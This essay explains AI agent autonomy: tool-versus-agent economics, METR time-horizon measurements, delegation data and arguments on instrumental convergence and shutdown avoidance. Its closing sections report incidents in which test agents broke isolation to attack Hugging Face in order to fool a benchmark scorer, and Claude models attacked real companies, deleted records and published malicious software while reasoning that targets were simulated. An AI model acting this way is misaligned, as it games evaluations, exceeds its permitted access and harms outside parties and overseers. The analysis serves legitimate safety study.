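Even if tools are safer, people may not stick to them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

The first reason is that people are slow. Suppose an AI needs one minute to choose an action, and a person needs five minutes to check it and carry it out. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total only from 6 minutes to 5.1. If the AI acts alone, the same improvement cuts the time from one minute to six seconds. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and a business gains more by removing the human step.

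Branwen's second reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, when to run a calculation and what to look up should give better answers than one that can only process what it receives. On this view, even a company that wanted only a good adviser would have a reason to build an agent.

Google's data centres are an early example of the first reason. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment, and human operators checked and carried out its recommendations. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), DeepMind reported that operators had found this too much work. It therefore let the system control the cooling directly within safety limits, and operators could still take over.

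Yang and Zhai make a related argument. They treat a limit on an agent's authority as a constraint in an optimisation problem, and constraints can rule out the best solution. This is mathematically sound, because the best option in a restricted set can never beat the best option in the full set. But "best" means best by the agent's objective. If that objective differs from the principal's, or if the agent makes mistakes, a constraint can improve the result for the principal. This is why Yang and Zhai want a balance between decision quality and safety.

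A simple calculation shows where the balance lies for a business. Let *c* be the cost of having a person check an action, *q* the probability that the agent has made an error, *d* the share of errors that the person would catch, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. Dropping the check saves money when:

c > q × d × L

If the agent errs once in a hundred times, a $2 check catches half the errors and each uncaught error costs $200, the check prevents an average loss of only $1, so the business does better without it. If each uncaught error costs $10,000, the check prevents an average loss of $50 and is well worth keeping.

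Better models reduce *q*, and Marchal and colleagues likewise expect the autonomy that people grant to AI systems to depend on how well the systems perform. When people trust AI advice out of habit and stop reading it carefully, *d* falls, and the business loses less by removing them from the process. A larger *L* favours keeping the human check, but only if the business bears the loss. If the losses fall on customers or neighbours instead, the business will drop the check too early.

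### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler disputed that AI had to be either a passive tool or an all-purpose agent. He expected highly capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document, and another might design a bridge. For larger projects, some services could propose plans, others could criticise them, and people could choose among the results. Even developing new services could be split up in this way. No single system would need long-term goals of its own.

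Drexler's services can act, so his position is compatible with much of Branwen's argument about speed. A service that adjusts cooling equipment every few minutes doesn't need approval for each adjustment or goals beyond cooling. But Drexler denies that competition pushes developers all the way to agents with broad, open-ended goals. The main difficulty for this view is coordination. If customers want a hundred services to work together on a year-long project, something has to coordinate them, and a single agent with a wide mandate might do that more cheaply than a committee of people.

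### What the spread of agents has settled

Agents became ordinary commercial products during 2025 and 2026. OpenAI reported more than 2 million weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million. By the end of September 2026, Codex and a newer product, ChatGPT Work, together had over 35 million weekly users, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). The 35 million figure includes ChatGPT Work, so it overstates the growth of Codex, but use of such products has grown much faster than use of ChatGPT as a whole.

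This is good evidence for the weaker half of Branwen's prediction. Developers that already had very popular advisory tools went on to build agents, even though tools are safer, and millions of people chose to use the agents.

The stronger claim, that agents will displace tools, remains open. The 35 million are about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Most people may have few tasks worth delegating, or may not yet trust an agent with them. User counts are also a poor measure of influence, since one agent working all day could have more effect than a thousand people asking for recipes.

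The figures don't show whether Branwen or Drexler is right either, because a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops is both an agent, by almost any definition, and a bounded service. Drexler's picture fits the current market less well in that companies now often put the same general-purpose model behind many products instead of building a separate system for each task. That makes it technically easy to widen an agent's job, but it doesn't show that customers want agents with no limits on their goals, time or budget.

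The products to watch are those whose work has no natural end. OpenAI describes some of its new agents as able to take on "ongoing responsibilities", which is closer to Bostrom's sovereign than to his genie. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) reports that one of them, called a dot, has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working when nobody is watching. In its example, a rival launches a competing product in the evening, and an employee phones the dot to ask it to rework the company's own launch. The dot works through the night and delivers a new plan in the morning, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether to use it.

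## Autonomy: how much agents can do alone and how much they are allowed to do

An agent like the dot has two kinds of autonomy: how much it can finish alone and how much the company lets it do without asking.

### Levels borrowed from self-driving cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5. They adapted the scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation.

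| Level | AI agent | Corresponding car |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | The driver does everything |
| A.1, restricted | Does one task automatically; the principal directly oversees the rest | One driver aid |
| A.2, partial | Does a range of tasks; the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control | Several aids together; the driver stays engaged |
| A.3, intermediate | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Drives itself in some conditions; the driver must be ready to take over |
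| A.4, high | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Needs no driver in some conditions |
| A.5, full | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Needs no driver anywhere |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't regard A.5 as a goal. The principal of an A.5 system has lost control of it, which they think is acceptable only if the system is robustly aligned, its capabilities are quite limited and its effects stay contained.

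The scale works poorly for coding agents, because a grade of A.2 could mean either that the agent would fail without help or merely that its user is cautious. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and reads every command before it runs. The agent is at A.2, because the programmer has to stay engaged and ready to take over. If the programmer then turns on automatic approval and goes to a meeting, the agent does the whole job alone, which looks like A.4, even though its model and tools haven't changed. Cars seldom raise this problem, because a level 2 car doesn't become a level 4 car when its driver stops watching.

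The grades also don't measure how long a task takes, so an agent that can work alone only on five-minute tasks may get the same grade as one that can work alone on a week-long project.

### How METR measures ability

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method's four steps.

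1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, that range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each comes with a program that scores the result. The version that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks.
2. Professional software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure.
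3. The AI attempts each task several times without human help, and the scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. α reflects the AI's general ability, and β is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, the gap is 2.3 doublings, and an AI with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

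The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the AI, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can keep running. An agent might need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

### The update of November 2026

GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

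The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

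Doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means growing tenfold in a year. In METR's January data, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, so the figure depends heavily on the starting point. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. That would take about 16 months at the fastest of these rates, 20 months at the 3.6-month rate and three years at the slowest.

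### How solid the numbers are

METR's curve is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AIs. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves also predicted results on held-back tasks better than METR's did.

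Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimate of each AI's general ability without converting it into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. That suggests the chart is a better record of ability than of working time. They are more doubtful about extending the method beyond the tasks they analysed, which go up to about 30 hours, because they see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the same line.

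The human times are another source of error. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various assumptions about them. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed more. METR's averages leave out people's failed attempts, and accounting for these raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92.

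ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, which could also change the doubling time. Still, the evidence for rapid growth is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

### From even odds to reliable work

A coin-flip chance of success is a poor basis for handing over a week's work. The simplest way to convert a 50% horizon into other levels of reliability is to assume that the agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then:

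S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Each additional *h* hours halves the chance, as with the half-life of a radioactive substance. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p*:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For a horizon of 40 hours:

- 80% success: 40 × 0.322 ≈ 12.9 hours
- 99% success: 40 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.58 hours, or 35 minutes

An agent that finishes half of its week-long tasks would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. To reach 99% on week-long tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours. That is 6.1 doublings away, which would take 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

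Real data fit this assumption only roughly. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts how the philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in 2025, when it matched METR's results well, and gave it up in 2026. Later analyses used a more flexible formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant. If it is below 1, the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. One analysis that Zhao cites put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. With a horizon of 40 hours, these values give:

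| Chance of success | κ = 1 (constant risk) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 11.4 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling risk of failure means that the agent fails more often on short tasks. If κ is below 1, the figure of 35 minutes is therefore too optimistic.

Zhao's main point is that the pattern across tasks can't show how the risk of failure changes within any one task. Suppose that half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a horizon of 100 hours, half suit it badly, with a horizon of one hour, and the risk is constant within each task. The agent would succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Its success rate drops steeply and then levels off because it fails nearly all the long tasks that suit it badly and few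 of the others. A similar pattern could appear if the risk fell as each task went on.

Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If METR's curve were right and the attempts were independent, the share would be about 60%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in how well they suit a given AI, so retrying a failed task will often not help. A business that learns what its agent is good at could delegate much longer tasks than the table suggests and still get reliable results.

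Zhao also considers the task length at which an AI has an even chance of succeeding in all of four attempts. In METR's data, the ordinary horizon, for a single attempt, is about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, it would be four times as long if the risk of failure were constant within each task, however much the tasks differed from one another. This suggests that the risk rises during a task.

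But the inference holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, and it may not be. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. On average, the models made more mistakes in the same first steps when the whole task was longer. Nobody yet knows how the risk changes within a typical task.

### Tasks without an answer key

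METR's older tasks are all scored by a program. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress on them may not carry over to work where success is harder to define. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. METR separately assessed the pace of AI research at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

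AI models did poorly on some tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models made some progress on test design. METR rated those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

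Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Developers can't easily train models for work whose success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction, because it is hard to reward correct answers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes results on tasks that employees had given to agents. Newsroom America reports the same kind of gap here, with the company's models doing worse on these tasks than on those in METR's original set, which were easier to do and to check.

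In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons at 80% success implied by METR's chart with horizons based on figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. For comparable models, the chart's implied horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of early September, Naam put the chart's horizon at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons only about 12 and 9 minutes.

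Naam extrapolated his figures for METR's chart from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so they aren't METR's own measurements. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. If a tenth of them are, an agent needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall, which roughly halves its 80% horizon under the constant-risk formula. But for impossible tasks alone to produce a 33-fold gap, they would have to make up between 19% and 20% of all tasks, just below the share at which no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Impossible tasks could therefore explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

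In September, OpenAI said in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it now had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 12-minute horizon also seems hard to reconcile with this, but both could be true. The internal horizon requires success four times out of five on whatever staff happened to ask for, whereas the announcement covers only well-defined tasks and gives no success rate.

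### How much people let agents do

Agents in METR's tests can act without anyone's approval, but outside those tests, users decide how much an agent may do without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much users allow, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers had built on its models.

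One measure of autonomy in Claude Code is the length of each turn, which is how long the agent works before it stops or a person steps in. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they get to know it. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users who approve each command have little reason to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one, but once they switch off approvals, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. With experience, people seem to move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping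 in when something looks wrong.

The second kind of oversight takes less effort, but it works only if someone is watching and the damage can be undone. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But such actions can add up over a long job. At that average rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions would take eight that nobody could reverse. The figure also doesn't measure the severity of these actions, which could range from sending an awkward email to deleting a database.

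### The gap between ability and permission

Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. By contrast, it put the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code at about 42 minutes.

The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the agent spent working. An agent that does five hours of human work in 42 minutes would be using all of its measured ability. METR also tests agents without interruptions or real consequences, whereas Claude Code often stops to ask its user a question.

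Better evidence comes from changes over time. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that some of the earlier supervision had been unnecessary or had become so. The longest turns also lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each better model if ability had been the only limit. Growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product probably all contributed to the increase.

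Part of the gap may be sensible caution, however. Under the constant-risk formula, an agent with a five-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. Checking on it every half-hour is too often for a user who can tolerate failure half the time, but not often enough for one who needs 99% reliability. Whether there is an overhang depends on how serious errors are and how easily someone can catch them, as does the business case for dropping a human check.

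More recent evidence suggests that people are delegating more. In a later report covering about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic has also made "auto mode" the default, so users no longer have to approve every routine command unless they change the settings. This could matter more than experienced users' habits, because many people never change a default.

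So far, people have mostly given agents authority over how to carry out a task. OpenAI says that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, but that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions require the kind of judgement that METR found lacking in current models, so OpenAI loses little for now by leaving them to people. If models become good at such decisions, leaving them to people will start to slow the company's work, and OpenAI will need to justify the practice by something other than the models' lack of ability.

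## Independent decision-making: when an agent settles what no person decided

An agent can work alone for days and still do only what its principal asked. Once it starts choosing aims or methods that nobody approved, it may gain influence separate from its principal's, depending on what it chooses.

### Four cases

In the mildest case, an agent chooses the steps toward a goal that a person has set. For example, a passenger names an address, and a driverless taxi picks the streets. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that such taxis could never serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action.

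An agent has more to decide when its goal is vague. If a city tells an agent to make a junction safer, the agent must decide whether that means fewer collisions or fewer serious injuries, which could call for different designs. Yang and Zhai foresee more decisions like this, as people set only broad objectives, such as societal welfare, and agents work out the sub-objectives and measures of success.

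An agent may also pursue its principal's goal through a sub-goal that the principal would reject. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people telling a system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

Lastly, an agent may have a final goal of its own, which it pursues as an end in itself. Yang and Zhai discuss a decision about whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. An agent that served the residents would consider their long-term welfare, while one that cared about its own operation would favour the station because it could then work more flexibly in the area.

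The test for the road-repair agent also applies here: whether the result changes to match when the principal wants something different. A different address sends the taxi somewhere else, and a city that cares most about cyclists can say so and get another design. The agent's choices still matter, perhaps a great deal if one model interprets instructions for a thousand cities, but only within what the principal left open. In Russell's example, however, the principal's wish that nobody be harmed has no effect, and neither do residents' wishes when an agent's own goal is to have the charging station for itself. An agent's influence is therefore separate from its principal's only when it pursues a sub-goal the principal rejects or a final goal of its own.

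In practice, it can be hard to tell a poor interpretation from a rejected sub-goal, because the principal may never have considered the question.

### How an assigned goal could lead to unwanted ones

Yang and Zhai expect few agents to be driven by survival, but an agent built to help people may need to keep running to help them. This is the basic idea of instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Bostrom developed in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. The argument has five premises.

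1. A capable agent has a final goal and chooses actions that make achieving it more likely.
2. Some things help with almost any final goal. An agent can't buy headphones or cure cancer after a shutdown, and most jobs are easier with more money and computing power.
3. Capable agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to seek continued operation and resources.
4. They will seek these things even at great cost to people, who own most of the resources and can shut the agents down.
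5. A sufficiently capable agent would succeed.

The conclusion is that humanity could lose control to an agent that nobody had designed to seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, warns against conflating several of these claims. Premise 2 is about what would help an agent, premise 3 is about what agents will do, and premise 4 is about how far they will go. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

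### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of the argument mathematically. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

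Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states. It is off in one of them and still running in the other three. The states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will head for the state worth 3. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and "off" gets the 3 in only six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. This happens without anyone giving the agent a desire to survive, because it is running in three of the four states.

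The general result compares two actions, where the futures open to the agent after the first include a copy of those open after the second, with the states relabelled. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, then under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many shuffles favour the first action, which leaves more options, as favour the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, strengthens the result for shutdown. In a toy environment much like the example, it raises the guaranteed share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters. The follow-up adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

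Turner and colleagues also define power, as an average of how well the agent could do under many different reward functions:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

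If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With ten places, each at most one step away, the power would be 10/11. Each extra option therefore adds less than the one before.

The proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. "Most" refers to a count that weights every shuffle equally, whereas developers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and they conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their theorem thus supports premise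 3, at least for idealised agents, but leaves premise 4 open.

### Does the counting prove anything about real agents?

Thorstad doubts that the number of states matters, and explains why with a variation called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep forever and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem favours entering Dreamland, which gives developers an easy way to retire a dangerous agent. One could object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this concedes that the number of states doesn't matter, so the fact that shutdown is only one state tells us little.

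A defender of the theorem could reply that most useful goals, such as curing patients, concern the outside world, and an agent in Dreamland can't cure anyone. That seems right, but it assumes something about which goals agents will have, and the theorem had seemed attractive partly because it didn't require such an assumption.

Thorstad also questions whether the shuffled reward functions describe agents that anyone might build. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could, in principle, have had the opposite values and robbed her, but it isn't just luck that they didn't, because upbringing pushes people's values in a particular direction. Training does the same for a model's values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

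Training can teach an agent something other than what its developers intended. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. The model refused on moral grounds. Its answer to a question may not show how an agent would behave hundreds of steps into a task.

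### Incentives and how strong they are

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts with agents whose desires are random. Rationality gives these agents only biases, including one toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward keeping their present desires. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

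*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies with an argument that doesn't depend on random desires. If an agent has a goal that takes time to achieve, and a person can stop it, the possibility of an override lowers its chance of success, whatever the goal is. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of the resulting pressure to avoid overrides, but not its size, gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

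Even the bias toward keeping one's goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require it. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* responds that developers will probably build AI with self-preserving preferences anyway, because humans roughly have them and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI without them. That prediction about engineering may be true, but it doesn't show that rational agents in general must keep their goals.

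Several critics question how strong the incentive is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't usually try to destroy every rival, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the standard scenarios assume a single overriding goal, whereas biological intelligence compromises among many goals.

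A simple inequality shows what these restraints have to overcome. Let *p* be an agent's chance of gaining more power if it tries, *G* the benefit to its goals if it succeeds, *F* the cost of failure, *H* the harm to people and *w* the weight that the agent gives to that harm. Trying is worthwhile for the agent when:

p × G > (1 − p) × F + w × H

For a weak agent, *p* is close to zero and the attempt isn't worthwhile even if *w* is zero. As *p* approaches 1, the risk of failure disappears, and only the agent's concern for people deters it. A moderate concern might be enough, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, but it would have to outweigh a much larger expected gain.

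Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but says the claim may predict little, because one often can't tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's final goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so it applies better to the agents in Yang and Zhai's forecast than to today's agents.

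### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into test software. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into this way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private databases and code.

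METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They didn't need to steal the answers, because they could already produce them. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

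METR based its account on the agents' messages, their actions and their chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. In these notes, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical. Yet of 533 agents that had been using the main message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. METR's report also quotes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

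The attack is clearly an example of agents pursuing a sub-goal that the principal would reject. It also partly fits premise 3, since the agents sought information and access to more systems, which would have helped with almost any plan for cheating. It fits the prediction about continued operation less well, since some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their own runs, because the results would help the others.

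These sacrifices are the best evidence in the report that some agents had moved beyond their assigned goals. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to help the group after its own run ended. But many of the volunteers had concluded that their own tasks were lost, and one researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR's remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation remains unsettled.

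METR's team had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which also limited the investigation. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. The team couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

### The Claude incidents

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find secret data held by a fictional target. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

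| Model | What it did | How it treated the question of reality | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library and entered a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real | Sub-goal the principal would reject |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Poor interpretation of a vague goal |
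| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts, then stopped | Concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet, and later realised its mistake | Steps toward a given goal, based on a false belief |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment | Probably a sub-goal the principal would reject |

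In July, Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning that favoured whatever let Claude continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

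The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly did so about 1% of the time. Anthropic also reran the moment just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. With clearer signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns either way.

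Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped the agent from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of the reruns. Reminding it which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% if three of its turns came in between.

These results weaken Thorstad's reply about moral understanding. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the software to the real library would be an attack and "not okay". At the same step, it decided that the library was probably simulated. The model could state the rule but found a reason why it didn't apply.

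### Reckless or rogue?

Many headlines said that the agents had "gone rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, similarly argued that the models in the Hugging Face attack had no agenda of their own, and that the people who designed the test had rewarded success, relaxed the safeguards and underestimated what the models could do.

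In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of these facts but finds the conclusion misleading. In the best-known thought experiment about dangerous AI, a machine that people have told to make paperclips destroys the world by pursuing that goal relentlessly. That machine wouldn't have gone rogue by Buckley's standard either. Häggström is right that a lack of independent goals is little comfort, since the agents that took Hugging Face's private data did so while trying to pass a test.

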